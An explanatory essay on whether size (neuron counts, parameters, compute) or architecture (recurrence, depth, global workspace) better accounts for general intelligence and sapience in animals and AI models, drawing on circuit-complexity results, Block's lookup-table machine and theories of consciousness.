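# Size and architecture as sources of general intelligence and sapience

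## What counts as size, architecture, general intelligence and sapience

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many unrelated domains, including new ones. Sapience is the capacity to represent one's own thoughts and reasons, judge them and change course accordingly. Human beings have both, biologists still argue over how far other animals do, and people who build artificial intelligence (AI) want to know how to produce them. One explanation is size, or how much material a mind has to work with. Another is architecture, or how its parts connect and what operations they perform. If architecture matters enough, a small, well-organised mind could be sapient while a much larger one is not.

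Crows do far more than the weight of their brains would suggest. Gogola, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *NSF Workshop Report*, describe crows that shape objects into tools, learn by watching other crows and recognise individuals of their own and other species, all with a brain far smaller than a monkey's. The northern minke whale has a brain of about 2.7 kilograms, nearly twice the weight of a human one. Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, dissected one such brain and counted its cells. They point out that there is no solid behavioural evidence for ranking whales and dolphins even level with the great apes, though some biologists have ranked them second only to humans in intellect. Whales are hard to test, however, because they have no hands and are too large for a laboratory.

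### Size

Measuring brain size by number of neurons instead of weight resolves part of the puzzle. Neurons, the cells that carry signals through a brain, are packed much more tightly in some species than in others, so a heavy brain may have relatively few. Researchers interested in reasoning usually count only the neurons in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of a mammal's brain. Birds lack this layered sheet, but they have a comparable region called the pallium, where neurons sit in dense clusters.

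These measures can rank the same two species differently. A minke whale's brain is heavier than a human's, but the human has about five times as many cortical neurons, because a primate's cortex stays densely packed as it grows, while the cortex of other mammals becomes less dense. The ranking can also depend on which neurons are counted. According to Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues' figures, the African elephant has about a third as many cortical neurons as a human, but 46 neurons in its cerebellum (a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement) for every one in its cortex. That gives it about 250 billion neurons in total, roughly three times the 86 billion that *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* gives for a whole human brain.

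A crow's brain isn't especially small if size is measured by number of neurons rather than mass. According to *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes*, parrot and songbird brains hold on average twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass, and some members of the crow family match some primates in pallial neurons.

Counting neurons also treats them as interchangeable, which they probably aren't. Neurons pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses, and a neuron with more synapses can receive signals from more sources. Neurons in the minke whale's cortex have shorter, less branched input fibres than those in the giraffe's, with fewer of the small spines that receive signals. Two cortices with the same number of neurons could therefore have very different numbers of synapses. The neuron counts are also disputed. *Quantitative relationships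 in delphinid neocortex* reports that the long-finned pilot whale has twice as many cortical neurons as humans, while Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues would expect it to have about a fifth of the human number.

AI models add two more measures of size, parameter count and computing power. Most current models are neural networks, made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the results and passes a signal on. Training sets the parameters. A parameter resembles a synapse more than a neuron, since it fixes how strongly one unit affects another. Computing power is the amount of arithmetic a model performs. As a rule of thumb, a language model does about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it writes. A model with 7 billion parameters that writes 10,000 tokens to reach an answer therefore does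 ten times the arithmetic of a 70-billion-parameter model that writes 100. Whether the first model counts as the "smaller mind" depends on the measure.

### Architecture

*If Intelligence Isn't Binary, What Is It?*, an essay in the tradition of the philosopher Aaron Sloman, treats an architecture as an arrangement of mechanisms, memory systems, communication pathways and layers of control. Some architectural differences are matters of amount, such as a larger working memory (the store for whatever a mind is using at the moment). Others are differences of kind, such as whether a system has any mechanism for scheduling its own deliberation. If it has none, enlarging its other parts won't obviously supply one.

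The cognitive scientist Allen Newell wanted to separate a mind's lasting machinery from its knowledge. Soar, the program he developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, has a working memory for the present situation, a long-term store of rules, and a procedure for choosing the next step. When the program gets stuck, it sets a subgoal, and it can store the solution as a new rule. Two copies of Soar can have the same machinery but different knowledge, so that one plays a game while the other plans a task.

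Newell counted Soar's way of learning as part of its architecture. People who work with neural networks usually separate the learning rule from the architecture, because they can vary one while holding the other fixed. The learning rule is the procedure that adjusts the parameters after an error. Training is the particular course of examples and corrections, and learned content is the knowledge and skill that results. If an engineer uses the same learning rule to train two identical untrained networks, one on chess games and the other on French novels, the networks will end up with quite different abilities but the same size and architecture. Culture and schooling do something similar for people, so a gap in ability between two minds may have nothing to do with size or architecture.

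The most common architecture for large language models is the transformer, which passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, the model's representation of a token can take in information from other tokens in the text. A transformer runs through the stack once for every token it writes. In a recurrent architecture, the network's output or internal state feeds back into it, so the same parts run repeatedly.

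Step-by-step written reasoning lets a transformer build on its own intermediate steps without any change to its layers. The model writes down a step, which becomes part of the text it reads before writing the next one. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues count this technique as a form of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own mental processes. That seems generous for the simplest cases, since a model can write out the steps of a sum without assessing any of them.

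What counts as architecture is unclear in two cases. The first is the scaffold that engineers often build around a model, which is software that supplies memory, tools, repeated attempts or other models to work with. Johnson and colleagues mention a system called MIRROR, in which a "thinker" writes an inner monologue and a separate "talker" uses it to address the user. A scaffold like this is part of the architecture only if the mind in question is the whole system rather than the model alone. The second and more important case is structure that arises in training. Training can produce internal mechanisms that no one designed, so a network with a plain layout might learn to do what a purpose-built monitoring module would have done. An advocate of size can therefore argue that a big enough network will develop the organisation it needs.

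### General intelligence

A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a human can learn to do both by watching them. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) uses this example to illustrate the generality that earlier AI programs lacked. Deep Blue, for instance, beat the world chess champion but could not play checkers. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter include generality in their definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which Gogola and colleagues adopt from among many definitions.

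*A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and scores models on ten cognitive domains. GPT-5, now an old model, scored 57%, with strong knowledge and very poor long-term memory. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues object that people are a bad standard because they are specialists. Magnus Carlsen is exceptional at chess by human standards but weak compared with an ordinary chess program. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have answered that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no actual brain has enough of these, and that people feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots. They would rather judge a system by how fast it learns new tasks, and how many it can learn,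 than by what it can already do.

Generality comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out a five-step scale, due to Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, that runs from mastery of one task to mastery of all human cognitive tasks. Such a scale assumes that minds can be ranked in a single order, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) deny in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*.

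Their argument starts from a definition close to Legg and Hutter's. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general the more kinds of goal and environment it covers. There are many kinds of each, and a mind can be strong in one and hopeless in another. To reduce that profile to a single number, somebody has to list the kinds and weight them. No list or set of weights is the right one, and an equally sensible choice could give a very different result, so an overall ranking reflects the choices of whoever made it.

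Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a mind more "familiar" or more "strange" depending on how much it thinks like us. They expect AI to stay strange, with superhuman abilities in some areas and errors that few people would make. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, much as people have optical illusions. On this view, neither one bizarre failure nor one excellent IQ test score is enough to show whether a system has general intelligence.

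Some evidence seems to count against them. When psychologists give people many different mental tests, the scores tend to rise and fall together, and one common factor usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, ran the same kind of analysis on 19 AI models and five benchmarks and found that the common factor accounted for 90%. But later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, which raises the figure, and models learn from overlapping bodies of text. On a four-benchmark set, the common factor fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning-trained models arrived, though the later figure is based on only four models and is weak evidence at best. Krakauer also warns that a statistical common factor need not correspond to a single cause inside the system.

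So both findings can be true. A group of similar minds with similar training may line up quite well on one scale, even if no neutral scale also covers crows and whales. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a chess program is narrower than a person by almost any plausible metric, so many comparisons are still possible. But on their view, we can't say that size or architecture makes a mind "more intelligent" without saying at which tasks.

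### Sapience

Bostrom and Yudkowsky use "sapience" for a set of capacities that go with higher intelligence, such as self-awareness and being a "reason-responsive agent". They use the term to ask whether a machine could matter morally for its own sake. A thermostat responds to a change in temperature, but it has no reasons to examine and reject. A walker who hears that a bridge is down, doubts the report, checks it and turns back is responding to reasons in the full sense.

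The word also has an older meaning, from the Latin *sapere*, to be wise, and Linnaeus named our species for its wisdom. The computer scientist George Mobus uses it in a similar sense in *Theory of Sapience*, but he means the brain's basis for acquiring wisdom over a lifetime rather than wisdom itself. In *The Components of Sapience Explained* he divides sapience into judgment, moral sentiment, a systems perspective (seeing how things are connected) and a strategic perspective (planning far ahead). He thinks most people have too little of it. A clever, self-aware but thoroughly short-sighted person would be barely sapient by Mobus's standard but would easily qualify by Bostrom and Yudkowsky's.

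The two usages overlap in one respect. Mobus describes a second-order process, triggered by ordinary conscious moments, in which the mind judges its own judgments. He also suggests, more tentatively, that sapience may occasionally let people observe their own thinking as it happens. Without the moral sentiment and the long planning horizon, his sapience is close to the capacity to represent one's own thoughts and reasons, judge them and change course. This is the part that researchers could hope to test in a bird or a machine. Mobus also thinks strategic thinking needs special circuitry and a considerable amount of "hardware", so he gives a role to both architecture and size.

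Sentience is the capacity to have experiences such as pain, and is distinct from sapience. A mouse can presumably suffer without ever reviewing its reasons. The definitions don't settle whether something could review its reasons and feel nothing, which remains an open question.

Metacognition is closer to sapience and easier to confuse with it. Someone who says "I'd better look that up, I always get it wrong" is using metacognition. Johnson and colleagues distinguish this kind of checking, which suits tasks with right answers, from perspectival metacognition, which weighs viewpoints that can't all be put on one scale. They add that wisdom takes more than metacognition, since most accounts of wisdom include concern for other people. Sapience in the core sense falls between metacognition and wisdom. An animal that declines a hard test because it feels unsure is monitoring itself, but it may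 not understand why it is unsure. Metacognition is therefore the part of sapience that researchers can test most easily, but passing such a test is only partial evidence for the rest.

Introspection is narrower still. A system introspects when it reports on its own internal states by accessing them. A model that outputs "I am probably wrong about this" because its training text contained many such remarks has not introspected, even if the remark is true.

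### Three claims about architecture, and four cases

People who say that architecture matters more than size may mean any of three things.

- **Sufficiency:** a mind with the right architecture will be sapient at any size.
- **Necessity:** no mind of any size is sapient without the right architecture.
- **Minimum size:** the right architecture produces sapience, but only above some size.

Each claim needs the qualification "given suitable learning", since a newborn has a human architecture but no reasons to examine yet. The sufficiency claim is hard to believe if taken literally, because three neurons are too few to represent a reason, however they are connected. Its defenders presumably mean that the minimum size is very low, in which case their dispute with defenders of the minimum-size claim is about where the threshold lies. The necessity claim could be true whether that threshold is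 the size of a bee's brain or a human's, and evidence that some huge mind is not sapient doesn't show that a tiny one could be.

Crossing size with architecture gives four cases.

| Case | What finding would fill it | What a contrary finding would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Small, suitable architecture | A small brain or model judges its own reasons and corrects itself on unfamiliar problems | If it fails and a larger copy of the same design succeeds, there is a minimum size |
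| Large, suitable architecture | Adult humans are the accepted example | Failure after ample learning would count against sufficiency |
| Small, unsuitable architecture | A small mind without the proposed design fails every fair test of sapience | Success would refute necessity |
| Large, unsuitable architecture | A large mind, skilled at many tasks, cannot assess or revise its own reasons | Success would refute necessity |

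If a "suitable" architecture just means whatever architecture turns out to produce sapience, the claim that sapience requires one is true by definition and no experiment can test it. To make the claim testable, a theorist has to name the feature in advance, such as recurrence, and then look for minds with and without it.

"Small" and "large" need to be defined just as carefully, because brains can rank differently by weight than by number of neurons. A whale has about as many cortical neurons as a baboon, so it is a weaker example of a large brain with an unsuitable architecture than its size suggests. A crow's brain is small by weight but has about as many pallial neurons as the brains of some monkeys.

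## What logic and computer science say about small and large minds

The clearest example of a large mind with an unsuitable architecture is an imaginary machine in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. The list is finite because English has a finite number of words and typing speed is limited. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write down whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would answer. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second line. After the person's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up.

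The machine would pass for a person, but Block thinks it has the intelligence of a toaster. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares it to a man who looks like a chess genius because he plays two grandmasters at once and uses each one's moves against the other. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. By "intelligent" he means able to think or reason at all, which is close to sapience.

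If someone asks the machine why it gave an answer, it will print a sensible justification, because that exchange is on the list too. If they point out a flaw in the justification, it may print a graceful retraction. So it would do well in any conversational test of sapience without representing or assessing reasons.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes this and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. One obvious gap in that behaviour is that the machine can't discuss anything that happened after the programmers finished their list. Block answers that not knowing about recent events isn't a lack of intelligence, and that the programmers could simulate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years.

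### Compactness as evidence of understanding

No one could build a lookup table with an entry for every possible input to a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 to the power of 1,000, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) cites a cosmological estimate that no observable process could involve more than about 10¹²² bits. A language model with a trillion (10¹²) adjustable parameters accepts inputs of this length, but it can't hold an entry for each one, so it has to reuse the same parameters across inputs, including ones that nobody anticipated.

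Some philosophers and computer scientists think this difference separates understanding from storage. Aaronson describes their argument, first made against John Searle's claim that a program could converse perfectly and understand nothing. They say that a giant table wouldn't understand its replies, but that no such table can exist. To explain how a compact program could converse equally well, we'd have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds the argument extremely interesting but declines to endorse it. He notes the strange consequence that two programs could give exactly the same replies, and one would have a mind *because* its demands on memory and time grow modestly as the conversation gets longer, while the other's grow exponentially.

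A pocket calculator is a good test of the argument. A table of products for every pair of 20-digit numbers would need nearly 10⁴⁰ entries, while the method children learn at school fits on a page. The calculator uses a compact method and gets every answer right, but it doesn't understand multiplication in any sense that involves reasons. We can infer from its compactness that it doesn't work by storing the answers, but not what kind of computation it does instead.

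Block also discusses Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a chatbot of about 200 lines of code that picks out words such as "father" and returns a stock question. It can respond to any sentence, but people who set out to probe it usually see through it soon. So the argument depends on both compactness and competence over a very wide range of inputs.

"Compact" has to cover both the length of a system's code and the memory it uses while running. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) treats a lookup table as a way of using memory to minimize computing. Suppose a short program could produce Aunt Bertha's replies. A slightly longer program could run it on every possible conversation, store the results and then answer from storage. The code would still be short, but the finished machine would work exactly like Block's. For short inputs, a table is practical. One covering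 all 2.5 billion possible two-token inputs would fit on an ordinary disk.

With those repairs, the argument works well as a claim about evidence. If a system is far too small to store its answers but still does well across many unfamiliar subjects, it must contain structure that it can reuse. Such structure is not enough to define understanding, and it falls even further short of sapience, because it might represent the world in detail without representing the system's own reasons.

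### Universal machines and their limits

The physicist David Deutsch gives size a much smaller role. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that some systems improve gradually until a small change makes them universal. Tally marks become unwieldy for large numbers, but ten digits and a rule about their position can express any number. Computers made a similar jump. Past a certain point, any computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks minds make such a jump too, and that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any other being can. In his view, an alien or an AI could be faster than us or have more memory, but it couldn't have a better kind of mind, and we could close the gap in speed and memory with technology.

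If Deutsch is right, there is no scale of minds extending above ours, and a brain that can't create explanations lacks general intelligence entirely, however large it is. He thinks AI still needs a program that can create explanations, so he attributes general intelligence to organisation rather than size.

The threshold for universal *computation* is low. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Rule 110, a row of on-off cells that change according to eight simple rules. With a suitable starting row, it can carry out any computation. But a 1980s home computer is also universal, apart from its limited memory, and it explains nothing until somebody writes a program that does. The step from universal computation to universal explanation is Deutsch's conjecture, which no theorem supports.

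A more practical objection is that a universal machine may be too slow or too small for its universality to matter. A person with a pencil could, in principle, run a language model with 7 billion parameters. Each token takes 14 billion operations, at two per parameter. If the person worked without stopping and each operation took ten seconds, a single token would take about 4,400 years. Computability theory does not distinguish between this person and a data centre. This illustrates Aaronson's complaint that the line between finite and infinite is "serenely insensitive" to distinctions we care about.

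Memory raises the same problem, because a universal machine strictly has unlimited memory and no brain does. Stephen Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), points out that adults can keep perhaps five or seven items in working memory, and thinks this is one reason people can't generally run programs in their heads. Paper helps, but then the universal system is the person together with the paper. Goldfeder and colleagues gave much the same answer to Hassabis and Musk. Deutsch could fairly reply that a crow can't use paper, so we still have to explain why humans can. Still, a small mind might have the right organisation but be too slow, or have too little memory, to finish reviewing a single reason.

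### What a fixed number of layers can't do

Results about depth, the number of steps that a system must carry out one after another, are more exact. They use a simple model of computation called a circuit, in which signals pass through a network of gates. A threshold gate switches on when enough of its inputs are on. TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve when the depth stays fixed however long the input is, and the number of gates grows only polynomially (no faster than some fixed power of the input's length). Even with these limits, the circuits can multiply long numbers and sort lists.

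*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ when it answers in one pass through its layers. The proof assumes that the precision of the transformer's internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length, which is generous because real models use a fixed precision. Liu and colleagues report that the limit holds for networks of any polynomial width, where width is the number of units working side by side. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the way transformers process all their input at once, which also lets engineers train them on an enormous scale. They suspect that any equally parallel design would face similar limits.

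For example, five cups in a row can be arranged in 120 ways. A machine with one internal state for each arrangement can track the shuffling by reading the moves one by one and changing state each time. It needs seven bits of memory and a rulebook with 14,400 entries (120 states times 120 possible moves), and it can follow a million moves as reliably as ten. Following a pea under one of the cups is easier still. *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (2024) describes a five-state machine that in effect does this, but even its task is too hard for TC⁰ if a widely accepted assumption in computer science holds.

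The assumption concerns a second class, NC¹. As *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) defines it, NC¹ holds the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the five-object shuffle is as hard as anything in NC¹, meaning that every other problem in the class can be converted into it by very simple steps. If fixed-depth, polynomial-size circuits of threshold gates could solve the shuffle for every length, TC⁰ would contain all of NC¹. Few theorists believe that it does, but the separation remains a conjecture. *Ceiling of a Task* (September 2026) calls it the paper's only unproved assumption. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, an OpenAI model may have shown in November 2026 that a general circuit needs slightly more than a linear number of gates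 to check a list for duplicates, though specialists have yet to confirm the argument. Even if they do, the conjecture will remain open, because separating the two classes requires ruling out every polynomial number of gates at fixed depth.

A machine with seven bits of memory can track the cups through shuffles of every length. If the conjecture holds, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do so in a single pass, even if its width grows polynomially with the length of the shuffle. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that tracking a chess position from a list of moves is just as hard, and *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) extends the result to following five or more shuffled objects on video.

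A wide enough network could still get around this limit by storing the outcome of every possible sequence, like Block's table, but for 1,000 moves it would have to store about 10²⁰⁷⁹ sequences.

Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their result applies only once the input is long enough, and a transformer may handle shorter inputs perfectly well. It can merge neighbouring moves in pairs, all at the same time, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. Ten rounds cover 1,000 moves and twenty cover a million, so a few more layers let a transformer handle much longer inputs.

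*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) tests this prediction on patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. One series of transformers had a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers. The other had 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. The input length a model could handle grew with depth roughly as the theory predicts, with about 4.8 more layers needed for each unit increase in the logarithm of the length. With depth fixed, width had to grow exponentially to handle longer inputs. A parameter count can't show this difference, because adding either depth or width this way adds parameters. Running the same layers repeatedly adds depth without adding parameters, which is the idea behind small recurrent models.

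### Writing the steps down

A transformer can also get around the limit by writing out the new arrangement of the cups after each move, then reading it along with the next move. Each step is easy, and 1,000 moves take 1,000 steps. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output, and Liu and colleagues confirm that written reasoning takes a transformer beyond TC⁰.

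*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that very short notes don't take a model beyond TC⁰. This holds when the length of the notes grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. With ten yes-or-no symbols there are only 1,024 possible sets of notes, and a wide circuit can check them all at once. Ten rounds of merging can track 1,000 moves because each round passes on results for the whole sequence, whereas a written symbol carries only a few bits. The proof doesn't establish exactly how long the notes must be to add power.

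Liu and colleagues extend results like these into a broader "serial scaling hypothesis", which holds that for many important problems, including reasoning and decision-making, progress requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computing. They compare many easy Sudoku puzzles with one hard puzzle that takes the same total arithmetic. Extra processors speed up the easy puzzles because many blanks can be filled in independently, but they don't help much with the hard puzzle because each blank depends on others.

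The paper defines a problem as "inherently serial" only if it remains out of reach even when depth can grow as any fixed power of the logarithm of the input's length. The cup problem doesn't meet this definition, because a modest number of extra layers is enough to solve it. Predicting Rule 110 does, assuming that some efficiently solvable problems can't be run in parallel, which is another widely held but unproved belief. The paper also classes simulating colliding particles and answering mathematical questions as inherently serial.

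Some designs look sequential but can't solve inherently serial problems. State-space models, which process text by updating a running summary, stay within TC⁰ in their common linear form. Liu and colleagues prove that diffusion models, which turn noise into an image or text over many steps, also stay within TC⁰ if the network that performs each step is in TC⁰. Ordinary recurrent networks and networks that repeat their layers can do more.

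The hypothesis is more plausible for exact simulation than for reasoning in general. Its proponents acknowledge that a problem can be serial in the worst case while most practical instances have shortcuts, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. People also reason with shortcuts. Someone who has seen many similar arguments can often spot the bad step without working through each one, and that experience takes storage.

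### What size does buy

Some limits on small systems apply regardless of architecture. A memory of seven bits has 128 possible states, so it can't keep track of 129 different situations. Storing the order of a shuffled pack of 52 cards takes 226 bits. By the same argument, three neurons that are each on or off can distinguish only eight situations, which is one reason to doubt that a three-neuron mind could be sapient.

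Larger models can also store more learned content. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained language models on invented biographies and found that they could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter if each fact appeared often enough in training. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, used random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. At these rates, a model with 7 million parameters holds between 14 and 25 million bits, or about 2 to 3 megabytes, which is too little to memorise an encyclopedia however its layers are arranged. A model with a trillion parameters could hold 250 to 450 gigabytes.

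Wolfram gives a more generous rule of thumb, that a network can remember a few times as many tokens as it has parameters. This can't apply to word-for-word storage of arbitrary text, because a random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries almost 16 bits, and a parameter that stores 3.6 bits has room for less than a quarter of one. Ordinary text is far more predictable, so it takes fewer bits per token to store. Wolfram also notes that memory gets "fuzzy" when a network has too few parameters.

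General intelligence probably depends on this kind of storage more than sapience does. A mind that handles medicine, carpentry and French needs many facts and skills, while a mind that knows little could still review its reasons within that limited knowledge. Some of the facts can be stored outside the mind, in books or databases, but the mind has to know enough to find and use them.

Wolfram thinks a larger brain could use more concepts as well as remember more facts. The world is full of processes that nobody can predict without running through every step, which he calls computational irreducibility. Brains can still make some predictions because even these processes contain "pockets of reducibility", regularities that allow a shortcut. A concept such as "rock" identifies one of these regularities. Human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, and Wolfram suggests that a larger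 brain might use millions of concepts, and perhaps a richer form of language to communicate them. It could then model the world more precisely and follow more deeply nested sentences.

Wolfram also claims that the core abilities of brains and neural networks depend on their size relative to the number of relevant features in the world, and not much on the details of their architecture. His evidence is that artificial networks passed a series of thresholds in ability as they grew, and that fairly simple designs can handle images, text and numbers alike. But larger networks usually get more training data too, so the thresholds don't isolate the effect of size. The millions of "emergent concepts" already inside today's networks may not be useful, since Wolfram wonders whether many are by-products of compression.

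His view conflicts less with the results on depth than it seems to. He says that both brains and language models have an "outer loop" that feeds output back in as input, and the theorems show that this feature is important. Someone could accept that most details of wiring don't matter and still think it matters a great deal whether a system has a loop.

### What the proofs leave open about sapience

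The machine that follows the cups beats a wide, shallow network at one task, but it doesn't represent its own reasoning and isn't sapient. Liu and colleagues' serial problems don't include self-assessment either. Reviewing a reason does seem partly serial, since a mind has to reach a judgment before it can find fault with it and change course. But a person may go through only a few such rounds before deciding, and a deep transformer might fit them into a single pass. The theorems are decisive only when the chain of dependent steps grows without limit.

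The simplest form of self-reference takes very little code. Some programs only a few lines long print their own code, and the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that any program can be rewritten so that it has access to a complete description of itself. A small system can therefore contain a representation of itself. Telling a good reason from a bad one is a separate ability, which may depend on how much the system knows about the subject.

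John Lucas and Roger Penrose tried to rule out reflective machines using Gödel's incompleteness theorem. They argued that a computer following fixed formal rules can never "see" that its own rules are consistent, whereas human mathematicians can. The standard replies, which Aaronson summarises, are that people have been wrong about the consistency of formal systems, and that the theorem doesn't apply to a machine that is allowed to make occasional mistakes, as people are. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their argument would apply equally to large and small computers.

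The theorems also concern what a network could do with the right parameters, which training may never find. In the experiments on depth and width, trained models came close to what the theory allows, but they were learning to recognise simple patterns. To prove a similar limit for sapience, someone would first have to turn it into a formal problem, with defined inputs and a way of telling right answers from wrong ones. That is easy for the problem with five cups, but much harder for judging whether one's own reasons are any good.

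## What theories of consciousness require of a mind's structure

Theories of consciousness name mechanisms that a mind either has or lacks, but they don't all explain the same thing. Dehaene, Lau and Kouider (2017) argue in *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* that the word "consciousness" conflates two kinds of information processing. The first is global availability, in which the brain selects a piece of information and makes it usable for speech, memory, planning or other purposes. The second is self-monitoring, in which the brain tracks its own processing and gets a sense of being sure or mistaken. When a driver sees a red light and can brake, mention it or remember it later, the information is globally available. A driver who then wonders whether the light was really red is self-monitoring.

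Self-monitoring is roughly metacognition, so theories that require it bear directly on sapience. Global availability matters too, because a mind can hardly judge a reason it can't access. Other theories require neither self-monitoring nor global availability and concern only experience, so they are theories of sentience.

### Access and self-monitoring

According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1988, the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, that work in parallel and mostly don't share their results. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of them. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, think that neurons with very long fibres do the broadcasting, and that these are densest in the prefrontal cortex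 (behind the forehead) and a few other regions. Information enters the workspace abruptly: activity from a faint image usually dies away in the visual areas, but above a threshold it "ignites" after about 250 milliseconds into a sustained pattern across much of the brain. The workspace holds very little at a time, which is why people absorbed in one task can fail to notice someone dressed as a gorilla.

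The theory therefore requires separate processors, a narrow shared channel, and connections that carry the channel's contents back to the processors. It sets no minimum number of neurons, and enlarging the visual cortex of a brain that lacked the channel wouldn't create one. To model why people miss obvious things, Dehaene and Changeux (2005) simulated what they call a "minimal network" in *Ongoing spontaneous activity controls access to consciousness*.

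According to higher-order theories, which the philosopher David Rosenthal helped to develop, a mental state is conscious when the mind represents itself as being in that state. Seeing red is unconscious until something in the brain registers that it is seeing red, so the mind needs two levels, with the upper one representing the lower. Attention schema theory, from the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, is more specific. In this theory, the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of that attention, much as it controls the arm using a model of the arm, and people who insist that they are aware of something are describing the contents of that model. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* quotes Graziano calling the theory "a foundation for engineering artificial consciousness".

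Neither theory gives a minimum size. Both describe abilities close to sapience, but a system could satisfy either theory without being sapient, because registering that one sees red, or where one's attention is, doesn't require judging whether a reason is good.

Researchers at Anthropic looked for a workspace inside the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which internal activity makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand texts, to produce that word now or later. This picks out the concepts that the model is ready to put into words. These concepts account for less than a tenth of the variation in activity in any layer, but the model's flexible reasoning depends on them. When the researchers replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French"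 while the model was reading a Spanish passage, it named the language as French and gave the country's old currency as the franc. But it still continued writing in Spanish, because its routine word-by-word prediction didn't use the swapped concept.

This workspace emerged in training without anyone designing it. A transformer has no obviously separate processors and no loops within a single pass, yet the result does much the same job as the workspace the theory describes. This supports the suggestion that a network with a simple layout can develop the organisation it needs. Dehaene and Naccache, leading defenders of the theory, call the finding a landmark, though they want stronger evidence of ignition. Further analyses found about six coherent ideas in the workspace at once, compared with three or four items in most estimates of human working memory.

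Before its training as an assistant, the network in this work already had a workspace but showed little sign of monitoring itself. After that training, words such as "damn" appeared internally when the model failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have. The two versions have the same size and architecture, so learned content must account for the difference. The evidence for self-monitoring is still thin (Dehaene and Naccache call it preliminary), but advocates of size or architecture would not have predicted this difference from their own position alone.

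### Recurrence and integrated information

Recurrent processing theory requires much less structure. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) summarises Victor Lamme's version, in which an image first triggers an unconscious wave of signals forward through the visual areas, and experience begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. In experiments, activity in the first visual area of the cortex rises after about 100 milliseconds when someone consciously sees a figure, but not under anaesthesia or when a second image masks the first. Because feedback within the visual system is enough for experience, the theory does not require a mind to monitor its own thoughts.

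The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory, which starts from experience rather than from the brain. He argues that every experience exists for its subject, is specific, forms a whole and has definite borders. The theory turns these features into requirements that a physical system must meet to be conscious. The main requirement is that the system must affect itself as a whole.

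To measure this, one can cut the system in two, at least in theory, and replace the signals that cross the cut with noise. If the cut makes no difference to how the system's present state constrains its past and future, the two parts were never one system. This is true of the sensors in a digital camera, since each works without the others. If every possible cut makes a difference, the system is integrated, and the difference made by the least harmful cut is its score, φ (phi). *Why does time feel the way it does?* (2024) explains that a conscious system must also have a higher φ than any system that overlaps with it. According to *Only what exists can cause* (2022), an experience is identical to the full set of causal relations within such a system, not just correlated with them.

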